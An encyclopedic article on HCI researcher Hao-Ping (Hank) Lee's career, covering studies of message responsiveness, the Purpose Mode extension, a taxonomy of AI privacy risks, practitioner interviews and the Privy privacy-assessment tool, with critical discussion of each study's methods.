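# Hao-Ping (Hank) Lee: career and research on AI, privacy and critical thinking

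## Education, internships and early research on attention

Hao-Ping (Hank) Lee is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how best to design them. HCI researchers interview users, run surveys, log activity on phones and web pages, and build prototypes to test whether a different design changes what people do. Lee specializes in usable privacy and security. Researchers in this area start from the observation that a privacy control does little good if people cannot understand it or have no reason to use it. They study how users and companies handle personal data, and build tools based on what they learn.

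Lee's doctoral research concerns how artificial intelligence affects privacy and how the teams that build AI products can deal with the risks. His best-known paper, however, is a 2025 survey with Microsoft Research on generative AI and critical thinking at work. His earliest papers were about attention, particularly why people answer some phone messages at once and leave others for hours. He returned to attention during his doctorate with a tool for people who find social media distracting.

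### Career

Lee first published with Yung-Ju Chang, a computer scientist who studies interruption and attention, in 2017. Chang was then at National Chiao Tung University (now National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University) in Hsinchu, Taiwan. Chang's CV lists six full conference papers with Lee between 2019 and 2021, five of them at CHI, the ACM Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, where several of Lee's later papers also appeared. The six papers cover the order in which people want to see their notifications, short crowdsourcing tasks that people do on a phone in spare moments, and how a smart-home assistant should communicate with its users. It is unclear which degree Lee took in Taiwan, or when, because Chang's CV lists coauthors but not students, and Lee's conference biography starts with the doctorate.

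Lee began that doctorate in the United States in 2021, at Georgia Tech. The university's directory of HCI students lists Sauvik Das and Thomas Ploetz as Lee's advisers and places Lee in the SPUD (security, privacy, usability and design) Lab, which Das now runs at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Lee also moved to Carnegie Mellon between 2021 and the end of 2022, as a journal article that went online on 20 December 2022 lists that affiliation. Neither university gives an exact date or a reason for the move, but Lee probably followed Das, since the adviser and lab were the same at both universities.

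The most recent dated biography of Lee accompanies the talk *Envisioning and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Consumer-Facing AI Product Concepts*, which Lee gave on 1 June 2026 at a conference of USENIX, a computing association. It describes Lee as a fourth-year PhD student at Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute, advised by Das and Jodi Forlizzi. That implies a start in autumn 2022, so the count apparently leaves out Lee's time at Georgia Tech.

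Lee interned under three mentors during the PhD: Philipp Winter at Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser; Advait Sarkar at Microsoft Research; and David Piorkowski at IBM Research. Lee names the three employers on the social network Bluesky but gives no dates. The Microsoft connection led to the critical-thinking survey, which Sarkar coauthored. The Brave internship is probably linked to Purpose Mode, the social media tool.

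Most of Lee's awards have been for privacy research. Lee's taxonomy of AI privacy risks won a Best Paper Award at CHI in 2024, and an interview study of people who build AI products won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security Symposium that year. In March 2026, a paper on Privy, a tool for spotting privacy risks early, received a Best Paper Honorable Mention at CHI. In October 2025, CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, named Lee a Presidential Fellow. The fellowship pays a year's tuition for doctoral students who work on security or privacy.

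### Why people answer messages, or leave them

Phones deliver messages as soon as they arrive, even at moments that don't suit the recipient. By the late 2010s, many HCI researchers had tried to predict better moments from data a phone can record, such as location, time of day and recent app use. The sender's identity seems like an obvious addition, since most people would expect to treat a message from a partner differently from one sent by a distant colleague. If they do, using data about relationships could improve the predictions.

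Lee, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Does Who Matter?*, tested this with experience sampling, in which participants repeatedly answer short questions during daily life. The team separated four aspects of receptivity to a message, which are roughly whether people notice it (attentiveness), whether they answer it (responsiveness), whether they can bear the interruption (interruptibility) and whether the moment is a good one (opportuneness). The context of the interruption predicted all four better than the characteristics of the relationship did, and the gap was widest for interruptibility and opportuneness. These results suggest that a phone that always lets favoured contacts through would often do so at a bad time.

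Greater engagement in the current activity and higher "mobile maintenance expectation" both predicted lower receptivity on all four measures. The second term refers to how much phone contact people expected as part of keeping up the relationship. One possible explanation for this less intuitive result is that expectations of constant contact feel like a burden. Earlier research by Hall and Baym had linked pressure to reply quickly with feelings of entrapment, but a correlation in Lee's data cannot establish that this was the reason.

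The study also found that a single question about closeness predicted receptivity as well as a standard 12-item closeness scale, which is useful to other researchers when participants have to answer about many contacts. This does not show that either measure predicted receptivity well. In a later summary of the study, Lee reported that "answering expectation", the degree to which people expect a particular contact to answer *them* immediately, predicted how responsive people said they were in the moment, while closeness and a feeling of obligation to reply did not.

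Lee also studied the problem using message logs instead of questions. *Predicting Smartphone Users' General Responsiveness to IM Contacts Based on IM Behavior*, a 2019 poster by Lee, Tilman Dingler and colleagues, used the instant-messaging (IM) histories of 33 people to predict how responsive they generally were to each contact. The best model reached an AUROC of 71%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Ninety days of history generally worked better than fourteen. The sample was small, and the score is well below what a system that holds back messages on a user's behalf would need.

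Relationships mattered less than expected, logs only partly explained responsiveness, and other groups' findings on the same factors conflicted. In *What makes IM users (un)responsive*, Lee, Chiang and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier studies disagreed because each had measured a different subset of the relevant factors. They went back to asking people why they did or didn't respond.

The team recruited through Facebook groups in Taiwan and chose 46 participants from 160 volunteers, aiming for variety in background and messaging habits. Each participant named 20 contacts on Facebook Messenger or LINE, the two most common messaging services in Taiwan, and filled in a short questionnaire about each. The 920 contacts included a barber and a Buddhist monk. The researchers used the answers as prompts in interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, in which they explored contrasts, such as why a participant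 replied to one colleague within minutes and to another the next day. Two researchers coded transcripts independently and compared their codes until they agreed at least 80% of the time on three new transcripts in a row. They reached that level after 17 transcripts and split the rest between them.

Five elements came out of the analysis:

- **Response habits.** People have a pace of their own, and a pace they think proper for certain kinds of contact, such as a new colleague. One participant could not stand seeing an unread-message count on the app icon, while another was simply tired of socialising.
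- **Need fulfilment.** A fast or slow reply can serve a purpose. One woman held back replies to a former boyfriend so as not to seem the one who cared more. A man answered a female friend slowly because his girlfriend would otherwise be jealous.
- **Perceived obligation.** Participants answered quickly when politeness or rank required it, as with a grandparent or an academic adviser, or when a delay would hold up other people's schedules.
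- **Perceived readiness and suitability.** A reply may need information, time or energy, and people weigh that demand against how ready they feel to meet it and how suitable the situation seems.
- **Pace and rhythm coordination.** People reply at a certain speed in order to set or keep up a pattern with a particular person.

The fourth element helps explain the 2019 result. Context had mattered most in that study, but Lee and colleagues now argued that the objective facts of a situation may count for less than the user's perception of them. Two people in the same kind of meeting may differ completely on whether they can reply. They therefore recommended that apps that share a user's context with contacts, such as being at work, also show how that user tends to behave in that context.

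The need-fulfilment and rhythm elements pose a harder problem for prediction. Much of the earlier research treated reply time as a result of circumstances, but in many of these interviews people chose when to reply with the other person's impression in mind. One participant pretended not to have seen a supervisor's messages, finished the work in the meantime, and then sent it at once to look efficient. Someone reading a log would see a slow reply and might conclude that the participant was busy or inattentive, because no sensor on the phone would detect the real reason.

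It is uncertain how far the five elements apply beyond this group. The participants' average age was 26, more than half were students, and all came from recruitment groups in one country. The researchers picked people for variety, so the study gives a range of reasons but doesn't estimate how common each one is. It also relies on self-report, and people may not know, or may not want to admit, why they left a message unanswered, although several of the stories are unflattering enough to suggest that participants were fairly candid.

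### Purpose Mode

On social media, the interruption often comes from the page itself. A user opens a site to send a message or look something up, and twenty minutes later is watching videos. Researchers call the design features that cause this "attention capture damaging patterns" (ACDPs). According to *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers and social media settings, Monge Roffarello and colleagues reviewed 43 papers and identified eleven such patterns, which exploit psychological vulnerabilities by deceiving or seducing the user. Infinite scroll and autoplay video are familiar examples. Platforms funded by advertising have a reason to use these patterns because they earn more when people stay longer.

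In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people regret, participants described opening an app for a specific reason but getting caught up in recommended videos first. One wanted to switch off Instagram's Reels, and another to have control over the algorithms.

Purpose Mode, a browser extension from a team that Lee led, gives users some of that control. Carnegie Mellon University's *Purpose Mode Helps Social Media Users Stay Focused* describes how it works on X, Facebook, LinkedIn and YouTube. Users can replace infinite scroll with a "show more" button, turn off autoplay, and remove the material at the sides of the page. Each change has its own switch, so someone who likes autoplay can keep it and still remove infinite scroll. Unlike a website blocker, the extension leaves the sites available.

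The university describes Purpose Mode as the work of a Carnegie Mellon team and does not mention Brave. However, the code suggests a closer connection, because *Purpose Mode* (2023) is a repository in Brave's account for experimental projects. It was created in May 2023 and last changed that October. Those dates would fit a summer internship, and Winter was Lee's mentor at Brave. Lee probably built at least an early version there, though neither the repository nor the university explicitly links the extension to the internship.

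The field study lasted two weeks and had 29 participants. In the first week they used social media as usual and answered questions about whether they felt distracted. In the second week they browsed with Purpose Mode. Reported distraction fell from 28% of the time to 7%. Lee presented the work at CHI in April 2025 and described the result on Bluesky as a fourfold reduction.

The arithmetic is right, but the causal claim needs more care. Comparing the same 29 people with themselves rules out the possibility that the tool's users were simply more focused to begin with. But everyone had the ordinary week first and the Purpose Mode week second, so anything else that changed between the weeks is mixed in with the effect of the extension. A week of questions about distraction may make people more watchful, and a new tool gets more attention in its first days than it will a month later. Participants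 also knew what the extension was for, which could shift their answers in the hoped-for direction even if their browsing stayed much the same.

A comparison group that answered the same questions for two weeks without the tool would address the first two of these problems, as would having half of the participants start with Purpose Mode and then go without it. Neither change would do much about participants' knowledge of the tool's purpose, for which behavioural data are more useful. Still, novelty and politeness alone would probably not produce a drop of three quarters, and the tool acts directly on features that users complain about. Purpose Mode probably did reduce distraction that week, though the study cannot establish by how much. The overall figure also doesn't show which switch was responsible.

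An older Facebook study, *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), logged how much people scrolled before and during two interventions. Average daily scrolling fell by 42% among people who received reminders of their goal, and by 73% among people whose newsfeed was removed. The groups were even smaller than Lee's, at about 15 people each. Part of the 73% drop was automatic, because removing the newsfeed left less to scroll. But participants also described using Facebook more for deliberate purposes such as messaging friends, which is the change Purpose Mode aims for. Scrolling logs don't show whether people welcomed or regretted the time they spent, and Lee's measure of felt distraction is closer to what users care about. A convincing test would collect both scrolling logs and reports of distraction.

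It would also have to run for longer. Das told the university that longitudinal studies could show the long-term effect on people's social media habits, and he suggested work with people with ADHD or other forms of neurodivergence, whom these patterns may affect differently. He also wants broader measurement to help regulators, who can do little without data. Purpose Mode is also limited to desktop browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome and Brave. It has no effect on the phone apps where the participants in *Before You Scroll Again* kept losing track of what they had come for.

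## How AI changes privacy, and what product teams do about it

Lee's privacy research examines whether AI changes the risks to people's privacy and whether the people who build AI products can deal with the changes. In one of the two award-winning papers of 2024, Lee and his colleagues sorted 321 reported incidents into a taxonomy to find out what AI changes. In the other, they studied how well prepared product teams are by interviewing 35 AI practitioners, meaning people who design, build or manage products that use AI.

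### Sorting the incidents

Privacy has no agreed definition, so it is hard to say what AI has done to it. In 2006 the legal scholar Daniel Solove classified the different things people mean by an invasion of privacy rather than seeking a single definition. His taxonomy has 16 categories in four groups, which cover collecting data, processing it, spreading it, and intruding directly on someone's life. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) used it as their baseline in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* because it predates modern machine learning.

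The incidents came from the AIAAIC repository, a public database, curated by journalism professionals, of controversies over AI and algorithms. On 16 August 2023 it held 1,049 cases, 364 of them with a privacy label. Two coders read the material on all 364 and kept the 310 in which a product that purportedly used AI or an algorithm had reached real users and put someone's privacy at risk. The team then drew 69 of the 685 unlabelled cases at random and found privacy risks in 11. These brought the total to 321 but added no new kind of risk, which the team took as a sign that it had looked at enough cases.

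The coders first decided which privacy risks each incident involved. Lee coded 132 incidents, adjusting Solove's definitions to fit, and a coauthor independently coded the same 132. The two settled their disagreements, then separately coded another 65 as a test. Their agreement averaged 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One coder then coded the remaining 124.

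They also decided what part AI had played in each risk. AI *created* a risk if its abilities or its need for data made the harm possible at all. It *exacerbated* a risk if the harm had another root cause but AI increased its scale, scope, frequency or intensity. Otherwise, AI left the risk unchanged. The team put the hacking of Verkada, which sells security cameras with face recognition, in this last group because they attributed the breach to ordinary poor security.

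By this method, AI created or worsened a privacy risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, or 93%. The table lists all 12 risks. Its counts add up to 820 because many incidents involved more than one risk.

| Risk | Meaning | Effect of AI | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Disturbing someone's solitude in physical space | Exacerbates | 160 |
| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording what someone does | Exacerbates | 150 |
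| Exclusion | Giving people no notice of, or control over, the use of their data | Exacerbates | 149 |
| Identification | Linking data to a particular person | Creates new forms | 124 |
| Aggregation | Combining data about someone to infer more than the data state | Creates new forms | 49 |
| Disclosure | Revealing or improperly sharing personal data | Creates new forms and exacerbates | 45 |
| Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent | Exacerbates | 39 |
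| Phrenology/physiognomy | Inferring character, emotions or social traits from someone's face, body or voice | Creates a new category | 27 |
| Increased accessibility | Making sensitive information easier for a wider audience to get | Exacerbates | 23 |
| Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about people | Creates new forms | 20 |
| Exposure | Revealing intimate matters that people learn to conceal | Creates new forms | 17 |
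| Insecurity | Protecting stored data carelessly, so that it leaks or outsiders get in | Exacerbates | 17 |

Eleven of these risks come from Solove. The other is named after phrenology and physiognomy, two discredited sciences that claimed to read character from the skull or face. Lee and colleagues added it because of products such as DeepScore, which lenders and health insurers have used to judge from people's voices whether they are being deceptive. They kept it separate from aggregation because the inferences have no sound basis and people have little control over their own features.

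The team did not keep Solove's other five categories. It merged appropriation, the use of someone's identity for another's ends, into distortion because the two always occurred together in the incidents. It found no cases of interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality or interference with people's decisions. Timing may partly explain this, since ChatGPT was less than a year old when the team copied the database. Lee and colleagues suggested that chatbots could get users to share secrets and that people could use fake images for blackmail.

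### One case: deepfake pornography

Deepfake software can put a person's face into a pornographic video without consent, and one incident in the dataset involved an illegal online business built on such videos. The incident qualified for inclusion because the software was in real use and harmed real people. The team classed this kind of harm as exposure because it reveals what people expect to keep private. They also judged that AI had created the risk, because the harm depends on the software's ability to generate the footage. Ten of the 17 exposure incidents involved making or altering content in this way. In the other seven, a system exposed something it had inferred. For example, the period-tracking app Flo allegedly shared users' menstrual timing and intention to get pregnant with Facebook.

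Both decisions about deepfakes are debatable. A fabricated video reveals nothing true about the victim's body, so it could equally be labelled distortion, although the scheme allows both labels. People also doctored photographs long before AI, which suggests that AI exacerbated an old risk. The risk is new only if it is described narrowly, as convincing fake video of almost anyone rather than as fake sexual images in general.

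Lee and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point either. Their method section gives recognising people from poor-quality images as an example of AI exacerbating a risk, but their results list the same ability among the new risks that AI creates. The high agreement scores cover only the type of risk. The two coders decided AI's role by discussing each incident, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed on it independently.

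The 93% figure depends on counting by incident, though not on where one draws the line between creating a risk and exacerbating it. If one counts each risk separately, AI made no meaningful difference in 133 of the 820 instances, about one in six. It made no difference in 76 of the 149 instances of exclusion, because companies can process data secretly with or without AI.

### What reported incidents can show

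Incidents enter a database like this one when someone notices them and a journalist finds them worth reporting. Cameras in a classroom are visible and newsworthy, while a company that quietly reuses customer records to train a model may never attract attention. The counts therefore reflect press coverage as much as harm, and a regulator cannot conclude from the table that intrusion is nine times as common as insecurity.

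Lee's team tested the repository's coverage by collecting 15 AI privacy incidents from social media, research papers and other sources, and found 13 of them in AIAAIC. Those 15 were already public, so the test shows that the repository captures known incidents but gives no information about hidden ones. The sample of unlabelled cases also suggests that the counts are incomplete. In that sample, 11 in 69 involved privacy, so roughly 100 more such incidents probably sat in the database unread. The team meant to include only systems in use, but one of its examples is a face recognition system for football stadiums that the Italian government was "on the verge of" introducing.

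These problems affect the numbers more than the list of categories, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a risk is real. The team wanted to avoid speculation, so the list will always lag behind the technology.

### Why privacy-preserving methods are not enough

Lee and colleagues argue that the existing techniques that engineers call privacy-preserving address only some of the 12 risks. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to a computation that the result barely depends on any one person's data. If two datasets differ in one person's record, the probability of any set of results can differ by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Federated learning trains a model across many devices or organisations, each of which keeps its own data and sends back only updates to the model.

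Both techniques protect the data that go into a model, but they don't address whether the model should exist. The team's example is a classifier that is supposed to tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. Even if a company trained it by federated learning, it would still make baseless judgements about people from their faces. Federated learning also wouldn't ensure that those people had agreed to the use of their photographs, or stop the company from passing on the results.

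Privacy Meter measures how much a model reveals about its training data, but it works only once the model exists, which is too late to prevent intrusive data collection. Ethics checklists are broader, but they tend to address privacy in general terms, so users have to think of AI-specific risks themselves.

Specialists in differential privacy never promised to stop deepfakes. Lee and colleagues say that all these methods have value, but they object to the idea that using one of them makes a product safe for privacy.

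### How others have used the taxonomy

In *Shaping the future*, an analysis for privacy professionals, Moraes and Previtali recommend the 12 risks as a starting point for assessing AI systems. Das presented the taxonomy in a keynote, according to the University of Michigan's *Celebrating Data Privacy Day 2025* (2025). *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) also cites the taxonomy. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that products have become less intrusive.

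Researchers with other purposes have found the categories in Lee's taxonomy too broad or have organised the subject differently. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025), which tests AI models that interpret images, objects that the taxonomy covers the ways AI can threaten privacy but does not identify specific violations. This limits its use for anyone who needs to label a particular photograph as sensitive or harmless. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) also uses the AIAAIC repository, and adds the circumstances that contributed to each type of incident at each stage of a system's life, which Lee's taxonomy covers in much less detail.

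*Privacy in the Age of AI* (Billiris, Gill and Bandara, 2025) draws on 45 studies instead of news reports. It lists 19 risks, grouped by whether the problem lies in the dataset, the model, the infrastructure or an insider. A security team may find this grouping easier to use because it shows which part of the system needs fixing. Lee's categories are based on what happens to the person, so they are more useful when a team is still deciding what to build.

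### What practitioners told the researchers

A taxonomy helps only if product teams have the time and inclination to use it. For *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies, most of them for 40 to 60 minutes. Each chose a consumer AI product they had done some privacy work on and answered questions about it. Recommender systems were the most common technology, followed by chatbots, language-processing tools and predictive analytics.

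The team organised the questions around the Security and Privacy Acceptance Framework, which Das and others published in 2022 to explain why people ignore good security and privacy advice. It describes three barriers: people may not know about a threat or what to do about it (awareness), may not want to act (motivation), or may want to act but be unable to (ability).

When asked what privacy meant for their product, 14 participants talked about leaks and unauthorised access, and 10 talked about identifying individuals. Only four mentioned exclusion, three surveillance and two secondary use. By contrast, 150 of the reported incidents involved surveillance and 17 involved insecurity. The two sets of numbers measure different things, but they suggest that practitioners think of privacy mainly as keeping data safe, while public controversies are more often about collecting the data at all.

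Participants did not mention threats such as attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. But the interviewers deliberately avoided prompting them about AI-specific risks, so participants may have known about these threats without bringing them up. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the omission may reflect companies' generic privacy procedures rather than ignorance. Follow-up questions naming each risk would have helped show whether participants knew about them.

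**Motivation.** Participants most often said they did privacy work to comply with law and company policy, a reason 19 of them gave. Nine mentioned business advantage or clients' concerns, and five a personal wish to build responsible AI. But compliance also gave teams a reason to stop there. When one lead designer wanted to go further, colleagues resisted because the product already satisfied the rules.

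Nineteen participants also described extra engineering costs, such as more complicated data pipelines. Seven said that privacy work fitted badly with career incentives, and one technical lead said that people who did it properly were promoted more slowly than their peers. The researchers conclude that practitioners face "many more inhibitors than motivators". They list six inhibitors and three motivators, but these counts don't measure how strong each influence is, and a legal requirement may outweigh several smaller discouragements.

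**Ability.** Eighteen participants had received company privacy training, which they often found too general to use. Eleven could consult privacy or legal experts, but that works only if someone recognises a question to ask. Nine struggled to apply privacy requirements to their own product. One pointed out that a postcode can look harmless and still reveal a person's likely race. Some teams skipped a new privacy discussion when a feature resembled an old one, even though reusing the old feature's data could itself violate privacy. The paper's title comes from a participant who had no way to compare their practice with other companies'.

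These numbers show how often a subject came up in conversation, not how common it is in the industry, so 19 of 35 does not mean that 54% of AI practitioners are motivated by compliance. The team recruited through alumni networks, social media and personal contacts, and most participants worked for North American or European companies. All of them had worked on privacy, so they were probably more aware of the risks than practitioners in general. Confidentiality agreements limited what participants could say, which may have hidden both good and bad practices.

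### What Lee thinks should change

Lee brings the two studies together in *Privacy in the age of AI*, the abstract of a talk for the engineering association IEEE. He says that AI both amplifies existing privacy risks and introduces some that earlier accounts did not cover. He proposes helping practitioners find the risks while a product is still an early idea, and weigh them against what the AI would add. The abstract has no date, but Lee probably gave the talk at the digital privacy workshop that IEEE (2024) held at Carnegie Mellon in October of that year.

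*Privacy in the Age of AI*, an essay in Communications of the ACM based on the same research, has more detailed recommendations. It calls for a map of which AI abilities create which privacy threats, a shared and regularly updated collection of good practice, and a design process that makes teams compare a product's usefulness with its intrusiveness. The essay supports the recommendation about design with an earlier study of a proposed Facebook feature that would let users share a post only with certain friends, such as those who like pizza. Participants liked the idea until they saw how much data processing it required, and most then decided it wasn't worth the loss of privacy.

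That study's findings on awareness are encouraging, but its participants had no deadline to meet and no promotion at stake. Better information alone will not help an engineer whose manager rewards speed. The interview paper's proposal is more promising. It would make the design process part of compliance, so that teams have to work through the risks of their particular product and report what they did. Compliance was the strongest motivator in the interviews, and the proposal would apply it to the work that participants found hardest to justify. The process could also become another form to fill in, especially if teams still lacked the expertise to do it well. In the talk, Lee said his group was building a tool to help practitioners with early product ideas, and that work led to Privy.

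## Privy, a tool for finding privacy risks early

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a structured review of how a product could harm people's privacy and how to reduce that harm. Writing one takes a lot of work and usually requires a privacy expert, so the designers and engineers who shape a product's first version rarely do it. The standard frameworks have also changed little to account for AI. Privy helps people without privacy expertise write an assessment while the product is still an idea. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the tool. The paper received an Honorable Mention at CHI, an award for the top 5% of submissions, according to the University of Maryland HCIL's *CHI 2026 Roundup* (2026).

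### The prototype

The team started from Farsight, a tool that uses a language model to help people imagine how an AI application could do harm, and adapted it to the 12 risks in Lee's taxonomy. Eleven practitioners from eight companies tried the prototype in hour-long sessions, each applying it to an AI product they had worked on. Some noticed uses of personal data or possible misuses they had not considered. One recalled a team that left privacy until the end and then needed another two weeks of engineering work.

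They also found the number of risks overwhelming and wanted to see which product feature each risk came from. Several asked for help fixing the problems and for more control over the generated text. The final version therefore ties risks to what the product does, has users rank them, adds a mitigation stage and makes every entry editable.

### How an assessment works

One version of Privy runs on a digital whiteboard and uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The other is a Google Doc that takes users through the same stages without AI. With the AI version, an assessment of a proposed "AI Meeting Assistant" would go as follows:

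1. The user describes the product's purpose, the data it needs and an example of its use. The assistant summarises meetings and follow-up tasks, needs audio and video from people's devices, and could produce a list of action items.
2. The user adds intended and unintended uses and says who would benefit from or exploit them. Meeting participants benefit from the action items, but a manager could misuse the tool to judge how engaged each person was, as one participant in the evaluation pointed out. The model offers four more uses, covering intended and unintended ones in both high-stakes and low-stakes settings.
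3. The model works out what the AI must be able to do for each use and what that requires, then merges the results into a summary. To recognise action items, the assistant needs the microphone and calendar data. The calendar was missing from the original description, which is the kind of gap this step can expose.
4. The model writes an example of each of the 12 risks and names the people it could affect. The user chooses which to include, edits them, rates their relevance and severity as high, medium or low, and puts them in order of priority. One participant expanded a suggested risk by explaining that the assistant might take screenshots and keep them on an unprotected server.
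5. The user writes a mitigation plan one risk at a time, carrying it forward so that one measure can cover several risks. The model helps only with questions. It first generates three possible features, aimed at making people aware of the risk, motivating them to act and enabling them to do so, and then turns each into an open question. The participant who worried about screenshots proposed making the assistant obvious to everyone in the meeting, and another proposed strict limits on employees' access to the data. The user also rates their confidence in the plan for each risk.
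6. Privy compiles the product description, the rated risks and the plan into a report that the user can edit and share by link. For the assistant, colleagues would see the need for calendar data, the danger of unprotected screenshots and the proposal to notify attendees.

### The evaluation

Twenty-four other practitioners from the US and UK took part in the evaluation. None was a privacy expert, though 19 reported at least some knowledge of the subject. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to each version. Half of each group assessed the meeting assistant, and the other half assessed Dynamic Audience Selection, a feature for choosing which groups of friends see a social media post. Participants had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 minutes to plan mitigations.

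Thirteen outside privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them. Each expert read four reports, and at least two experts read each report. They rated their agreement with statements about the reports' quality on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3 meant "slightly disagree" and 4 meant "slightly agree". The table gives the average ratings.

| Measure | AI version | Template |
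|---|---|---|
| Risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| Plan addresses the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Plan is a good starting point for the team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| Plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| Plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The AI version also scored higher on the clarity of the risks, their fit with the chosen category and the quality of the whole assessment. All these differences were statistically significant. For relevance, the regression coefficient was 1.95, so the odds of a higher rating were about seven times higher with the AI version (e^1.95 ≈ 7). The analysis of whole plans adjusted for differences between experts but not for several experts rating the same plan, so it probably overstates the certainty of those results. But the missing adjustment alone is unlikely to explain gaps of a point or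 more on a six-point scale.

Lee and colleagues conclude that both versions help practitioners produce high-quality assessments. That seems fair for the risks, but the template's mitigation scores are all closer to "slightly disagree" than to "slightly agree". Practitioners in both groups were more confident, rating their strategies as effective for 56 of the 72 risks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that mitigation was the weaker part. Participants wanted examples of how similar products had handled the same problems.

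The AI helped people describe risks more than it helped them choose which risks to describe. The experts also named the three risk types they considered most important for their assigned product. Four of the six experts on Dynamic Audience Selection chose aggregation. Nobody who assessed that feature with the AI version picked it, while the template group picked it twice. For the meeting assistant, all seven experts chose surveillance, which appeared six times in the template group's reports and three times in the AI group's. These numbers are too small to show that the AI made practitioners' choices worse, but there is no sign that it brought their priorities closer to the experts'.

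Practitioners rated the two versions about equally. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the AI version averaged 76.0 and the template 75.6 (p = 0.95). Ratings on five questions about usefulness didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.10 to 0.87). With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. All five estimates leaned towards the template, most strongly for help with mitigation, even though experts preferred the AI group's plans. Perhaps people expected more from a tool that used AI. One user of the AI version felt that the mitigation ideas had been their own and that Privy had given little help.

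The study also didn't compare Privy users with practitioners who used an ordinary PIA form or a general-purpose chatbot, so it can't show how much Privy improves on what teams could already do. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the AI either, because one group worked on an interactive whiteboard and the other in a document.

### Could users rely on it too much?

Participants often put the model's text into their reports, sometimes unchanged. The experts graded only the finished documents, so someone who accepted a good suggestion without thinking could score as well as someone who had reasoned it through. Including reports written by GPT-4.1 alone would have helped show how much the practitioners added.

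Lee and colleagues tried to prevent over-reliance on the model with "design friction", deliberate obstacles to accepting its output. Users must judge the relevance and severity of a suggested risk before they can include it, and they answer the mitigation questions themselves. Some participants took their own precautions. One wrote down ideas before looking at the model's questions, and another dismissed "obtain consent" as too basic to count as a mitigation. A third warned that less experienced colleagues might accept whatever looked good.

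These comments show that some users were alert to the problem, but they were thinking aloud in a recorded session, which probably made them more careful. The study did not measure over-reliance. A direct test would include some plausible but wrong suggestions and count how many users accepted them, with and without the friction.

In the workshop paper *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that provocations, which are prompts that challenge the user's thinking, work better when they use knowledge of the field. They draw on Privy and ArtBot, a chatbot that asks people questions about artworks. Privy might ask how a feature could encourage people to review their sharing settings regularly, where a general-purpose tool might just ask "Why?" Their argument is plausible, but they call it speculation, and neither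 tool's evaluation included generic prompts for comparison.

The paper's observations about users are more informative. Some people expected Privy to produce a complete assessment from a brief product description, and resisted being asked to contribute. Others distrusted AI and delayed consulting it, so they made little use of features meant to reveal their blind spots. People who knew the subject well sometimes found the questions condescending, while novices could treat the tools as experts and trust their suggestions too much. This overreliance matters most for Privy, which is built for people who are not privacy experts. Von Davier and colleagues suggest adapting the questions to the user's expertise.

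They also describe "content gates", which make users contribute their own thoughts before they get more help from the AI. One participant in the evaluation suggested withholding the mitigation questions until users had written down their own ideas, so the gates apparently did not cover the whole workflow. The suggested change would be easy to make and test.

*PrivacyAkinator* (2026) instead uses multiple-choice questions that a language model generates. Qiyu Li and Haojian Jin, who developed the tool, argue that developers should set out how a product handles data before they judge its risks. In their evaluation, the structured questions improved coverage of privacy-relevant decisions and reduced mental effort. The format might suit the Privy user who found the suggested risks "a lot to juggle". But choosing from a list makes it easier to accept the model's framing, and Li and Jin share the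 concern about over-reliance.

### From assessments to decisions

Nobody has tested whether Privy makes shipped products more private. The participants spent 40 minutes assessing someone else's product idea, with no launch date to meet or manager to persuade. They expected trouble at work, where one predicted that their boss would say privacy was not the first priority, and another said that leadership could hear about a risk and release the feature anyway. Lee and colleagues recommend long-term studies with real product teams, which could track which proposed mitigations are included at launch.

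They also called for a benchmark that compares AI-generated assessments with those of experts. *PIA-Bench*, published in September 2026, covers automated privacy impact assessment with language models and cites Privy. Better models may well improve on GPT-4.1's suggestions, though users might then have less reason to question them.

In a June 2026 talk, Lee presented Privy's reports as a "first draft". Product teams would identify likely risks and propose mitigations, so that privacy experts could focus on the decisions that matter most for that product. USENIX's *PEPR '26 Conference Program* (2026) lists the talk in the same session as one from Meta on using language models to turn written privacy requirements into technical controls, which happens later in development. The evaluation supports this modest role, since the experts judged the risks more favorably than the mitigation plans.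 It did not test whether the drafts save experts time, or whether experts who start from a draft overlook risks it leaves out.

Lee had made a more ambitious case at the Privacy and Public Policy Conference on 10 February. In the talk's abstract, *PRIVY: Operationalizing Privacy Policy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues describe the tool as a way to "empower non-privacy-experts rather than replace expert privacy review". They argue that it could help teams turn general legal requirements into product decisions early on, and that it could give companies that buy AI products, and the people those products affect, more information about the risks. Lee and colleagues add in their slides that this would make companies' privacy claims easier to contest.

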